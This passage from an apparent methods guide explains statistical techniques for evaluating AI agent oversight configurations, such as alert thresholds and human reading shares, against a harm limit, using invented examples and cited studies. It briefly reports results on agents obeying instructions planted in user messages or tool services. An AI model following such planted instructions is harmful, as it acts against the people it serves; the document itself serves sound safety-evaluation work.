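Suppose one configuration has a harm rate of 5% and the other fifteen have 10%. In the first round, the best configuration will have 0.75 harmful runs on average and each of the others 1.5, so the ranking depends largely on chance. The evaluator would drop the best configuration in this round about 24% of the time. Even so, successive halving would choose it in roughly 55% of sweeps, compared with 38% if the evaluator ran every configuration 60 times and picked the one with the lowest observed harm rate. A larger first round would reduce the risk of dropping the best configuration early but leave fewer runs for later rounds.

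Statisticians call the general problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Successive halving fixes the budget and accepts whatever error rate results. The alternative is to fix the error rate and let the budget vary:

1. Run every configuration a few times and calculate a confidence sequence for each.
2. Drop any configuration whose lower limit is above another's upper limit.
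3. Repeat with the rest until one remains.

If the sixteen sequences have a combined error rate of 5%, the chance of ever dropping the best configuration is at most 5%. But a configuration with no harms in 60 runs would still have an upper limit of 15% on its harm rate, so the evaluator could drop only configurations that were far worse. If two configurations were nearly equal, the evaluator could use up any budget without being able to drop either one.

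*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tested successive halving on stored results from 34 runs of coding agents, each on the same 48 software issues. The target was to choose, in 80% of decisions, an affordable agent that was not significantly less accurate than the best affordable one. Successive halving reached this target for $354, or 6.55% of the $5,400 that the full evaluation had cost. The criterion is lenient with only 48 issues, since one agent that met it was 14.6 percentage points behind the leader. With a quarter of the full budget, the method chose the exact best agent in 60.5% of decisions, though its choices were only 1.4 points worse on average.

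Their version could also drop an agent before running it at all, which puts expensive configurations at a disadvantage. An additional rule that stopped the search when further gains looked small saved money but led to worse choices. In the main results, where the evaluator is assumed to know the cost of each task in advance, successive halving was cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks. Without that knowledge, it was cheapest on four.

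Other results also favour dropping weak candidates. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026), successive halving chose among small add-ons to a language model as well as equal allocation did, with fewer than half the evaluations. However, *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), which compares ways of choosing model settings on a budget, describes equal allocation as a strong baseline when the gaps between candidates are similar.

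Stopping early and dropping weak configurations does not show that the winner is safe. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, note that methods such as successive halving offer no guarantee about the configuration they select. A guarantee requires a separate test of that configuration against the limit.

### Why the averages are biased

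Successive halving biases measured harm rates in the same way as the adaptive search for a threshold described earlier. If all sixteen configurations have a true harm rate of 10%, the eight that survive the first round will have an average measured rate of about 4.3%, and the eight that are dropped will average about 15.7%. An estimate of the strict threshold's effect based on such averages would therefore partly reflect chance.

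Early stopping exaggerates effects in a similar way. If the strict threshold actually reduces harm by 5 points, a result that crosses Pocock's boundary at the first look will show a reduction of 10 or 11 points on average, because a reduction below about 8 or 9 points would not have been significant. Ho and Thomas give an estimate that corrects for the stopping rule, and Perini and colleagues suggest shrinking the result towards zero. If the company intends to use a configuration, measuring it again with fresh runs is simpler.

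### When to keep a fixed design

The company keeps its fixed sweep of 960 runs, mainly because it wants to know whether the effect of the alert threshold (A) depends on the reading share (C). Estimating that interaction requires runs at all four combinations of A and C, and successive halving might drop every configuration that has one of those combinations. Interactions also take the most runs to estimate, so the company has few runs to spare.

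Stopping early and dropping configurations also have practical problems. Stopping early saves nothing if the runs happen in parallel and all finish before anyone has labelled them. Successive halving keeps measuring the surviving configurations after the others are dropped, so a model update between rounds could distort the comparison. Rounds of 15 runs per configuration also would not fit the company's review sessions, each of which keeps A and C fixed for 40 runs.

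The confirmation runs test only one configuration, which passes if no more than 6 of 240 runs are harmful. Once a seventh harmful run occurs, the configuration can't pass, so the evaluator can stop without changing either error rate. If the true harm rate were 10%, the seventh harmful run would occur after about 70 runs on average, and stopping then would save about $850. The evaluator adds this stopping rule to the plan before the confirmation runs begin.

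## Estimating effects and interactions from a finished sweep

The company's finished sweep produced 960 labelled runs. Engineers who didn't know the configurations read every run that the automatic scorer flagged and confirmed 61 as harmful, or 6.4% of all runs. The table gives these invented results as harmful runs out of 60.

| Threshold and reading share | Small model, no caution | Small model, caution | Large model, no caution | Large model, caution | Total out of 240 |
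|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, a quarter read | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| Lenient, all read | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Strict, a quarter read | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Strict, all read | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Sixty runs are too few to tell much about any one configuration, even the one with no harmful runs. The estimated effects of the settings are more reliable because each uses all 960 runs.

### Fitting a logistic regression

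The simplest estimate of an effect is the difference between two rates. Of 480 runs, 42 were harmful under the lenient threshold and 19 under the strict one, so the strict threshold reduced the harm rate by 4.8 percentage points. A regression, which fits one equation to all the runs, helps when the groups are unequal or when the evaluator wants to include interactions and differences between tasks.

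The usual choice for a harmful-or-harmless outcome is logistic regression. It models the logarithm of the odds of harm, *p*/(1 − *p*), because a straight line fitted to the rate itself can predict rates below zero. For the sweep, the equation is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁A + *b*₂B + *b*₃C + *b*₄D + *b*₅AC + *u*.

Each letter is 0 at the setting's starting level and 1 at its other level, so AC is 1 only when the threshold is strict and the person reads everything. The last term, *u*, adjusts for the task.

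Without B, D and the task adjustment, the estimates are *b*₁ = −1.03, *b*₃ = −0.53 and *b*₅ = 0.42. When the person reads a quarter of the escalated actions (C = 0), the strict threshold multiplies the odds of harm by *e* to the power of *b*₁, an odds ratio of 0.36. When the person reads them all, the exponent is *b*₁ + *b*₅ and the odds ratio is 0.55. Reporting *b*₁ as the overall effect of the threshold would exaggerate that effect.

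Managers will find percentage points easier to use than odds ratios. To convert, the evaluator predicts every run's chance of harm from the fitted equation, first under the lenient threshold and then under the strict one, and averages the differences. In a balanced sweep like this one, the average is again about 4.8 points.

### Allowing for shared tasks and sessions

The 960 runs are not independent, because each task has two runs with opposite levels of every setting, and each review session has 40 runs with the same levels of A and C. Cluster-robust standard errors allow for this by adding up the prediction errors within each cluster before squaring them. Runs in the same session share a reviewer threshold, so an unusual threshold pushes their errors in the same direction and increases the standard error. A task's two runs are on opposite sides of the comparison, so their errors partly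 cancel, which reduces the standard error.

| Clusters allowed for | Standard error of the threshold's effect (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.57 |
| Tasks | 1.35 |
| Sessions | 1.77 |
| Tasks and sessions | 1.58 |

The variance that accounts for clustering by both task and session is the task-clustered variance plus the session-clustered variance, minus the variance for independent runs: 1.82 + 3.12 − 2.46 = 2.48. Its square root, 1.58, is close to the figure for independent runs only because the two clustering corrections happen to nearly cancel.

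| Setting | Harmful runs at the starting level | Harmful runs at the other level | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: threshold | 42 | 19 | 4.8 (1.5 to 8.1) |
| B: checking model | 32 | 29 | 0.6 (−2.1 to 3.3) |
| C: reading share | 36 | 25 | 2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) |
| D: written caution | 34 | 27 | 1.5 (−1.2 to 4.1) |

Only the threshold has a clear effect (p = 0.006), which remains significant after correcting for the plan's five tests.

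Cluster-robust standard errors are reliable when there are many clusters, because the method estimates the noise from the variation between them. The 480 tasks are plenty, but the 24 sessions are barely enough, so the intervals for A and C use a *t* distribution, which makes them slightly wider. With six or eight sessions, the standard errors would often be much too small.

The task-level bootstrap also needs many tasks. The evaluator draws 480 tasks at random from the original 480, allowing repeats, keeps both runs of each task drawn, and recalculates the effect. The evaluator does this 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method works for almost any quantity, including a difference in percentage points. This version doesn't account for sessions, so it suits B and D better than A and C.

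The third option is a model with random effects, which gives each task its own baseline risk, the term *u*, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the model estimates from the data. This works well when tasks have unequal numbers of runs, but it relies on the assumed distribution, and the fit can fail when most tasks never produce harm. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, could not estimate a logistic model with random effects and used a linear probability model instead. That is a reasonable fallback when the aim is to estimate a difference in percentage points.

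A random-effects model also estimates the odds ratio within a task, which differs from the odds ratio across all runs. In the sweep, 33 tasks led to harm only under the lenient threshold, 10 only under the strict one, and 9 under both. The within-task odds ratio is 10/33, or 0.30, while the ratio across all runs is 0.43. Both are correct, but one study's within-task ratio is not comparable with another's overall ratio. Giving each task an ordinary coefficient instead of a random effect would be a mistake, because with two runs per task the estimate becomes the square of the within-task ratio, or 0.09.

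### Interactions depend on the scale

Suppose the strict threshold reduces the share of runs that are harmful from 20% to 10% when a person reads a quarter of the escalated actions, and from 10% to 5% when they read them all. The threshold halves harm in both cases, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. There is a clear interaction on a difference scale, because the threshold prevents 10 harmful runs per hundred in the first case and 5 in the second. Logistic regression uses odds, and would show almost no interaction because the odds ratios are 0.44 and 0.47.

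A deployment decision usually needs the difference between harm rates. If a strict threshold takes the same reviewing time in two cases but lowers the harm rate by twice as many percentage points in the first, that time prevents twice as much harm there. Ratios are more useful for applying a result to tasks with a different level of risk. A threshold that lowers the harm rate by 5 percentage points on tempting tasks can't do so in everyday work with a harm rate of 1%, but it might still halve the rate.

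In the company's sweep, the strict threshold reduced harm by 6.7 points when the person read a quarter and by 2.9 points when they read everything. The interaction is 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 11.8, so we can't tell from this sweep whether reading more makes the threshold less useful. The plan should have specified the scale for this test, because the choice could determine whether an interaction is significant in another sweep. Here the result is inconclusive on the odds scale too.

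Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. If a setting reduces harm in one condition and increases it in another, the two effects have opposite signs on all three scales.

### Partial pooling

An evaluator can estimate a configuration's harm rate from its own 60 runs, which is noisy, or from the main effects of its settings, which ignores interactions between them. Partial pooling combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the configuration's own runs when there are more of them or when configurations differ more from one another.

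*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for this kind of analysis. In its simplest example, a model answers questions in two domains, coding and reasoning. The log-odds of success in each domain come from a normal distribution with a shared mean and a standard deviation *σ*, which the analysis estimates along with the other parameters. Because the domains share this distribution, a result in one also informs the estimate for the other.

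They recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points. Evaluations this small can be unavoidable because one task can cost hundreds of dollars, according to the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement. The estimates stay stable because they also draw on related groups and the prior. But with so few runs, they depend heavily on whether those groups are similar and the prior is reasonable.

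Two configurations in the company's sweep show how much this can matter. The lenient threshold with all read, the large model and no caution had 1 harmful run in 60, but its settings' main effects predict a harm rate of 8.0%. The strict threshold with a quarter read, the small model and the caution had none, and its main effects predict 4.7%. The pooled estimate is

weight × measured rate + (1 − weight) × predicted rate,

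where the weight is the variance of the true differences left over after the main effects, divided by that variance plus the noise variance. The table shows how the estimates depend on *σ*, the standard deviation of the leftover differences in log-odds.

| *σ* | Weight on the configuration's own runs | Configuration with 1 harm in 60 | Configuration with no harms in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0% | 4.7% |
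| 0.1 | 0.03 | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.7% | 0% |

The sweep gives an estimate of about 0.35 for *σ*, which puts the first configuration above the 5% limit and the second below it, although their counts differ by only one. But sixteen configurations can't determine *σ* precisely, so the prior matters. HiBayES uses half-normal priors, which are the positive half of a bell curve. A prior with a width of 0.1 puts the chance that *σ* exceeds 0.35 at about 1 in 2,000, while a width of 0.5 makes it almost even. Luettgau and colleagues use both widths in different parts of their models. The narrow prior did little harm in their first example, where the estimates were 47% and 84% and the data from 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions outweighed it. In a small sweep, it would make nearly all configurations with similar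 settings look alike.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested how the wording of a task affects a coding agent's costs. It used only five tasks, so the data barely determined how much the effect varied between them. The paper estimated that cutting a specification down to its requirements and success criteria raised costs by 22.4%, but it did not report this effect as established because the interval excluded zero only under the tightest prior.

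Luettgau and colleagues argue that using a prior at least makes the assumptions explicit, and they recommend prior predictive checks, in which the evaluator simulates results from the prior alone and sees whether they look plausible. The evaluator can also compare how well different models predict held-out data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without pooling across five laboratory tasks, and chose the pooled one by cross-validation. Neither check replaces repeating the analysis with a wider and a narrower prior. If changing the prior moves a configuration's estimate across the safety limit, the evaluator needs more runs of that configuration.

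### Showing that two levels are equivalent

The larger checking model reduced harm by 0.625 points, with a standard error of 1.37. The evaluator tests whether the two models are equivalent within the company's 3-point margin, using two one-sided tests. In the first, the null hypothesis is a reduction of 3 points or more. The estimate is (3 − 0.625)/1.37 = 1.74 standard errors below 3, which gives a p-value of 0.04. In the second, the null hypothesis is an increase of 3 points or more, and the p-value is 0.004. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the evaluator can claim that the models are equivalent within the margin.

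The same test can be read from a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side. Here this interval runs from −1.6 to 2.9 points, just inside the margin. The 95% interval extends to 3.3 points, so the models would fail the test if the company had meant that one. The plan specified only "the whole interval", without a confidence level, so the evaluator should report both results rather than pick one now.

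The margin also looks too wide in hindsight. The harm rate with the small model was 6.7%, so a reduction of 2.9 points would prevent more than two-fifths of the harmful runs. The company would probably consider that important, so it should have set a smaller margin and done the extra runs needed.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest instead treating two models as performing equivalently if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This can make equivalence easier to conclude with less data. With 50 harms in 500 runs, the Wilson interval is 7.7% to 12.9%, and with 1 harm in 10 runs it is 1.8% to 40.4%. The first interval is inside the second, so the two configurations would count as equivalent even though the second could be three times as harmful. Two one-sided tests avoid this because a wide interval can't fit within a fixed margin.

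### Safety Under Scaffolding

A large published sweep shows how these methods work together, and how an average can mislead even when the statistics are careful. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, each with a direct call and three scaffolds:

- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools
- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer and the first may revise it
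- map-reduce, in which the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

The benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), agreeing with the user's opinions (sycophancy), and refusing the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench). After exclusions, 60,112 scored evaluations remained. Most were multiple-choice questions, so the study measured answers rather than harmful actions.

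Gringras fitted a logistic regression with terms for scaffold, model and benchmark, and clustered the standard errors by question. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. ReAct and the critic each lowered it by 0.8 points. A large study can detect effects too small to matter, and these two were statistically significant even though their 90% intervals were within the registered margin of 2 points, which made them equivalent to no change. Clustering narrowed the intervals because every question appeared under all four conditions. For ReAct, the interval was −1.2 to −0.2 with clustering and −1.7 to 0.2 without it.

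The results for each benchmark are much less reassuring. The table shows the change in safe answers, in points, and bold marks the differences that passed the equivalence test.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | **−0.2** | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | **+0.3** | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | **+0.6** | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | **−0.5** | +6.7 |
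| All four | **−0.8** | **−0.8** | −7.3 |

The critic seemed harmless overall because gains on sycophancy and TruthfulQA offset most of a large loss on BBQ. On BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Without BBQ, the critic would have raised the average score by about 2 points. The finding of equivalence therefore depended on the mix of benchmarks.

Averaging over models hid even larger differences. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average rate of independent answers by only 0.4 points, but it lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised it for Llama 4 by 18.8. Because these effects have opposite signs, no change of scale would remove the interaction, and a developer using either model would learn almost nothing from the average.

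The narrow interval around the 7.3-point loss also applies only to these six models. Their changes under map-reduce were −15.5, −15.1, −6.9, −6.1, +0.8 and +0.9 points. Treating the six as a sample from a wider population of models gives an average of −7.0 and a 95% interval from −14.6 to 0.6, so the sweep provides only weak evidence about other models.

Some of the loss occurred because map-reduce usually dropped the benchmark's answer options when it split up a question. In a follow-up on 200 questions, putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. The loss might therefore be smaller on tasks without answer options.

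### Specification curves and changes of plan

Analysts make many defensible choices, such as whether to count an unreadable answer as unsafe. A specification curve plots the estimate from every combination of a list of these choices. Gringras's main curve had 18 analyses, which combined three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two treatments of unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. The critic's effect was significant in 15 and ReAct's in 12.

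A wider exploratory curve varied nine choices across 384 analyses of five models. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them and significantly lowered safety in 233. For the critic, 74% of the analyses in this curve showed a significant improvement, the opposite of the main result. The conclusion about map-reduce therefore holds under most choices, but the one about the critic does not. These proportions are not probabilities that a finding is true, because the analyses reuse the same data.

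A specification curve tests only the analysis choices included in it. An earlier version of the study scored refusals by searching for keywords, although the registration specified a language model as judge. The two scorers agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). With the judge instead of the keywords, one exploratory finding about DeepSeek changed from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6, and a 28.6-point fall in another measure disappeared. Gringras concludes that the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. In a side experiment, a scoring program counted the word "I" as an answer letter, which inflated a gap between two agent frameworks from 15 points to 48. Gringras found that error by reading the raw responses; the specification curve had not revealed it.

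The study also departed from its registration in several ways, which Gringras lists:

- The registered analysis was a model with a random effect for each question, and the clustered regression replaced it.
- Mistral Large 2 joined the original five models.
- The original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge, so Gringras registered a replacement set in an addendum.
- A configuration error halved the output limit for scaffolded runs.
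- The specification curves were much smaller than the 1,000 to 2,000 analyses planned.

None of these is likely to explain a 7.3-point loss that appears in every main analysis. They matter more for the two effects of 0.8 points. Gringras did not fit a matching random-effects model, so we can't tell whether these two effects would have stayed significant under one. Both lost significance when Gringras left out Opus, which had also helped to build the test software.

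### Averages over unlike configurations

Averages have the same problem in the sweep of office agents by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, which crossed four scaffolds with five models. With GPT-5.5, 215 of 328 runs were unsafe under the OpenClaw scaffold and 218 under Codex. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the numbers were 254 and 295. Switching from OpenClaw to Codex raised the unsafe rate by less than 1 percentage point for GPT-5.5 and by 12.5 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an average effect would describe neither model.

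The 328 cases came from only 76 original tasks, so Zhou and colleagues resampled whole tasks to calculate their intervals. Among runs in which the agent met the planted instruction or defended against it, 75.8% were unsafe, with a 95% interval from 72.1% to 79.5%. The interval reflects variation from the choice of tasks but not from repeated runs, because the researchers ran each case only once per configuration. Giving every task equal weight, instead of every case, lowered the estimate to 72.0%. Both weightings are valid, but one measures the average unsafe rate across cases and the other across tasks, and the evaluator should choose between them in advance.

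Their results also show that the task-level bootstrap fails when a comparison has only one task. Only one task allowed a matched comparison between instructions planted in the user's message and instructions planted in a tool service. The difference was 50 points, with an interval from 50 to 50. Resampling a single task always returns the same task, so the interval has no width even though the uncertainty is very large.

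An analysis can model the differences between unlike configurations directly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a Bayesian model to 29,923 agent results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with a separate term for how well each model and scaffold work together on each benchmark. These terms can change which agent ranks first even when the models' average effects stay the same.

In the company's sweep, the strict threshold's 4.8-point effect is the average of its effects at the two reading shares, 6.7 and 2.9 points. The two effects have equal weight because the sweep ran both shares equally often. The company will use only one reading share, so the evaluator reports both effects with their intervals. These intervals are wider than the interval for the average because each effect is estimated from half the runs.

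## Testing many configurations against a safety limit

As calculated earlier, testing four useless settings gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Testing sixteen useless changes to an agent's oversight, each with its own runs, raises that chance to 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

In the company's finished sweep, 6 of 60 runs were harmful under the starting configuration, and none were harmful with the strict threshold and the written caution added. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.027 for this difference, but it is the most favourable of the fifteen comparisons the evaluator could make with the starting configuration. The simplest way to allow for this is to multiply the p-value by fifteen, which gives 0.41.

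### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability that a set of tests gives at least one false positive. For the sixteen useless changes, it is 56%. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the significant results, counting the share as zero when nothing is significant. If a set of tests always gave 20 significant results, exactly one of them false, the false discovery rate would be 5% and the family-wise error rate would be 100%.

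When a false discovery means deploying an unsafe configuration, the family-wise error rate matters more than the false discovery rate. The company will deploy only one configuration, so it doesn't benefit if the other nineteen on the list are safe. It will also tend to pick the configuration that completes the most tasks, which often has the least oversight, so an unsafe configuration may have a better chance of being picked than a safe one. The false discovery rate suits early screening, such as testing many wordings of the written caution, where a false lead results only in an extra follow-up test.

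Correcting for multiple comparisons sets a stricter significance level, which makes any real effect easier to miss, including an increase in harm. Evaluators should therefore not use these corrections to dismiss warning signs.

### Four corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose the company compares five new configurations with the starting one, using the same large number of runs for each, and gets the invented p-values below. The other columns show the threshold for each p-value under four corrections, with significant results in bold.

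| p-value | Bonferroni | Dunnett | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | **0.010** | **0.012** | **0.010** | **0.010** |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | **0.012** | **0.0125** | **0.020** |
| 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.012 | **0.0167** | **0.030** |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.025 | **0.040** |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so five tests at 1% have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, even if the tests are related.

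Dunnett's method compares several configurations with one baseline. All five comparisons use the same baseline runs, so if those runs include more harms than usual, all five configurations look better. False positives therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one is lower than for independent tests. This allows a slightly less strict significance level of 0.012 for each comparison. The method assumes that measured rates are roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when there are only a few harms.

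Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It controls the family-wise error rate under the same conditions as Bonferroni's correction and never finds fewer significant results, so it is usually the better choice.

Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at or below a threshold of *k* × 0.05/5, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. The standard guarantee assumes independent tests, but comparisons with a shared baseline are not independent. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli, which Farzaneh and Simeone describe, works under any dependence. It divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, and only the first result stays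 significant.

### Whether to correct at all

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. The earlier test of 10% against 5% had 80% power with 432 runs at each level. If it were one of sixteen tests with Bonferroni's correction, its power would drop to 44%, and restoring it to 80% would take 793 runs at each level.

The choice of which tests to count together can also look arbitrary. An evaluator who put all sixteen tests in one report would use a level of about 0.003, while one who split them evenly across four reports could use 0.0125 for the same data. Partial pooling avoids this choice by moving extreme estimates towards the values predicted from the other configurations, so a configuration that did well by chance stands out less.

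These objections are strongest when the aim is to learn which settings matter, because the evaluator can then report every effect with its interval and let readers judge. They are weaker when the company will choose one configuration to deploy. In that case, the evaluator should count together the tests of every configuration the company might have chosen, even if they are spread across several reports. Partial pooling also doesn't guarantee a particular error rate unless its model is roughly right, and in the company's sweep its estimates depended heavily on the prior.

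### Learn-then-test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned these corrections into a method for choosing settings that meet a limit. The method takes a trained model and tests its settings on separate calibration data. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) built on this method to decide when a language model could skip its later layers while writing a word, which made the model up to three times as fast.

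For the company, the method has five steps:

1. List the candidate configurations, the safety limit and the accepted error probability *δ* before looking at the calibration runs.
2. For each configuration, take as the null hypothesis that its harm rate exceeds the limit. Rejecting this hypothesis certifies the configuration.
3. Calculate a valid p-value for each, meaning that an unsafe configuration has at most a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, at most a 1% chance of one below 0.01, and so on.
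4. Apply a correction that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below *δ*.
5. Deploy any certified configuration, chosen for any reason, or none if the list is empty.

The method treats a configuration as unsafe until the data show otherwise, so an evaluator who does too few runs ends up with no configuration to deploy.

When each run is either harmful or harmless, the exact p-value is the probability of seeing no more than the observed number of harms if the true harm rate equalled the limit. With no harms in 200 runs and a 5% limit, it is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Farzaneh and Simeone's examples use Hoeffding's inequality, which also works for scores between 0 and 1. For the same result, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of exp(−2 × 200 × 0.05²) = 0.37. No result could be better than zero harms, so an evaluator using this inequality could never certify a configuration at this limit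 with 200 runs. Both p-values are valid, but the evaluator should use the exact one.

In the last step, the company can choose any certified configuration because the correction covers all of them together. With *δ* at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that none of them exceeds the limit, so the company can pick the one with the highest completion rate, even if it measured completion in the same runs.

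### Eight alert thresholds and a 5% limit

In this invented example, the company runs the agent 200 times at each of eight alert thresholds, for $8,000. It wants a threshold with a harm rate of 5% or less and accepts a 5% chance of error.

| Threshold | Harmful runs out of 200 | p-value | Tasks completed | Bonferroni | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.0004 | 58% | certified | certified |
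| 20 | 2 | 0.0023 | 64% | certified | certified |
| 30 | 3 | 0.0090 | 69% | – | certified |
| 40 | 4 | 0.026 | 73% | – | certified |
| 50 | 3 | 0.0090 | 77% | – | certified |
| 60 | 6 | 0.12 | 80% | – | fails |
| 70 | 4 | 0.026 | 82% | – | not tested |
| 80 | 11 | 0.70 | 84% | – | not tested |

Bonferroni's correction requires a p-value of 0.05/8 = 0.00625 or less, which means two harms or fewer. It certifies thresholds of 10 and 20, and the company would deploy 20, at which the agent completes 64% of tasks.

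Fixed-sequence testing instead tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, here starting with the strictest, each at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first failure. A threshold now passes with up to four harms, because the p-value is 0.026 for four and 0.062 for five. Every threshold from 10 to 50 passes and 60 fails, so the company can deploy the agent at 50, where it completes 77% of tasks.

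This procedure doesn't need to divide the error level among the thresholds. It can make a mistake only if it passes the first unsafe threshold in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Any mistakes after that don't raise the probability of making at least one.

The drawback is that the procedure ignores the threshold of 70, which had only four harms. Benjamini and Hochberg's method would certify six thresholds, including 70. The company would then choose 70 for its completion rate, even though the evidence for it is tied for the weakest of the six.

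At this sample size, the choice of correction greatly affects a threshold's chance of passing. A threshold with a true harm rate of 2% would have a 63% chance of passing if tested first in a fixed order, and 24% with Bonferroni's correction.

The evaluator can base the testing order on a pilot or on judgement but not on the calibration runs. A bad order doesn't raise the error rate, but it can stop the procedure before it reaches a safe configuration. Fixed-sequence testing works well when harm changes almost steadily in one direction, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Reviewer fatigue could break that pattern. In the earlier example with five thresholds, the strictest had 9 harms in 200 runs, so a sequence starting there would have stopped at once.

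Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points, with the error level divided among them. If the company starts at both 10 and 50, each sequence is tested at a level of 0.025, and a threshold passes with at most three harms. In the sequence starting at 10, thresholds 10, 20 and 30 are certified and testing stops at 40. In the sequence starting at 50, only 50 is certified and testing stops at 60. The company can still deploy 50, and could have done so even if the strictest thresholds had failed.

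Fixed-sequence testing continues only after a configuration passes. An evaluator might instead test their preferred configuration, see it fail, and try the next one at the same 5% significance level. Two such attempts could have nearly a 10% chance of approving an unsafe configuration, so they need a correction for multiple testing.

The company's sweep had 60 runs for each of sixteen configurations, which is too few for learn-then-test with Bonferroni's correction. Certifying a configuration would take 113 runs without harm. The 240 confirmation runs avoid this problem because they test a single configuration on fresh tasks, which needs no correction.

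### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee means that if the company repeated the whole exercise many times with new runs, then in at least 95% of the repetitions every certified threshold would have a true harm rate of 5% or less. It does not mean that at least 95% of certified thresholds are safe. If all eight thresholds had true harm rates above 5%, the procedure would certify one or more of them in at most 5% of the repetitions, but every threshold it certified would be unsafe.

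The p-values also assume that the runs of each configuration are independent. The pilot's 200 runs gave only about as much information as 80 independent runs. With that much clustering, even 200 runs without harm would have a p-value of about 0.017, too high to pass Bonferroni's correction. Different configurations can share the same tasks, though, because both corrections allow their p-values to be correlated.

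The limit applies to the average over tasks like those in the calibration data. A configuration could cause harm in 30% of database tasks and still meet the 5% limit if database tasks were a tenth of all tasks and the rate for the others was 1%. The guarantee also no longer holds if the tasks, the model or the users change after certification.

Farzaneh and Simeone's monograph presents learn-then-test as a general way to choose a model's settings after training. One of its experiments uses twelve versions of an image classifier and a 20% limit on the error rate. Over 100 random splits of the data, choosing the version with the lowest measured error exceeded the limit 53% of the time, compared with 3% for learn-then-test.

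That gap is hard to interpret. The version with the lowest measured error always has the lowest p-value, so if learn-then-test certifies any version, it certifies that one. They then chose the certified version with the lowest error, which is the same version. Learn-then-test could therefore do better only by certifying no version at all. In the one run they show in detail, with 10,000 calibration images, the chosen version had an error rate of 16.1%, and both methods would have selected it.

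The monograph also covers testing against several limits at once, which would suit a company with a separate limit for irreversible harms. A configuration has to meet every limit, so its p-value is the largest of its p-values for the individual limits. Pareto testing uses one part of the data to find the configurations with the best trade-offs and put them in order, then applies fixed-sequence testing to them on the other part. In a test on a wireless network with delay limits for two classes of user, certifying configurations against only one limit led to violations of the other in 83% or 87% of trials, depending on which limit was used.

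Another example in the monograph shows the danger of controlling the wrong error rate. The aim was to find the shortest prompt that let a language model classify film reviews with at most 20% errors. The method that found the shortest prompts controlled the false discovery rate at 10%. But the user deploys only the shortest certified prompt, and controlling the false discovery rate doesn't limit the chance that this prompt exceeds the 20% limit.

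### Candidates written during the search

If no candidate passes, the evaluator will want to write a better one and try again. If the evaluator bases each new candidate on the calibration results, the candidates gradually adapt to the quirks of those data. Dividing the error level by the number of candidates tried is then no longer enough, because different results would have led to different candidates.

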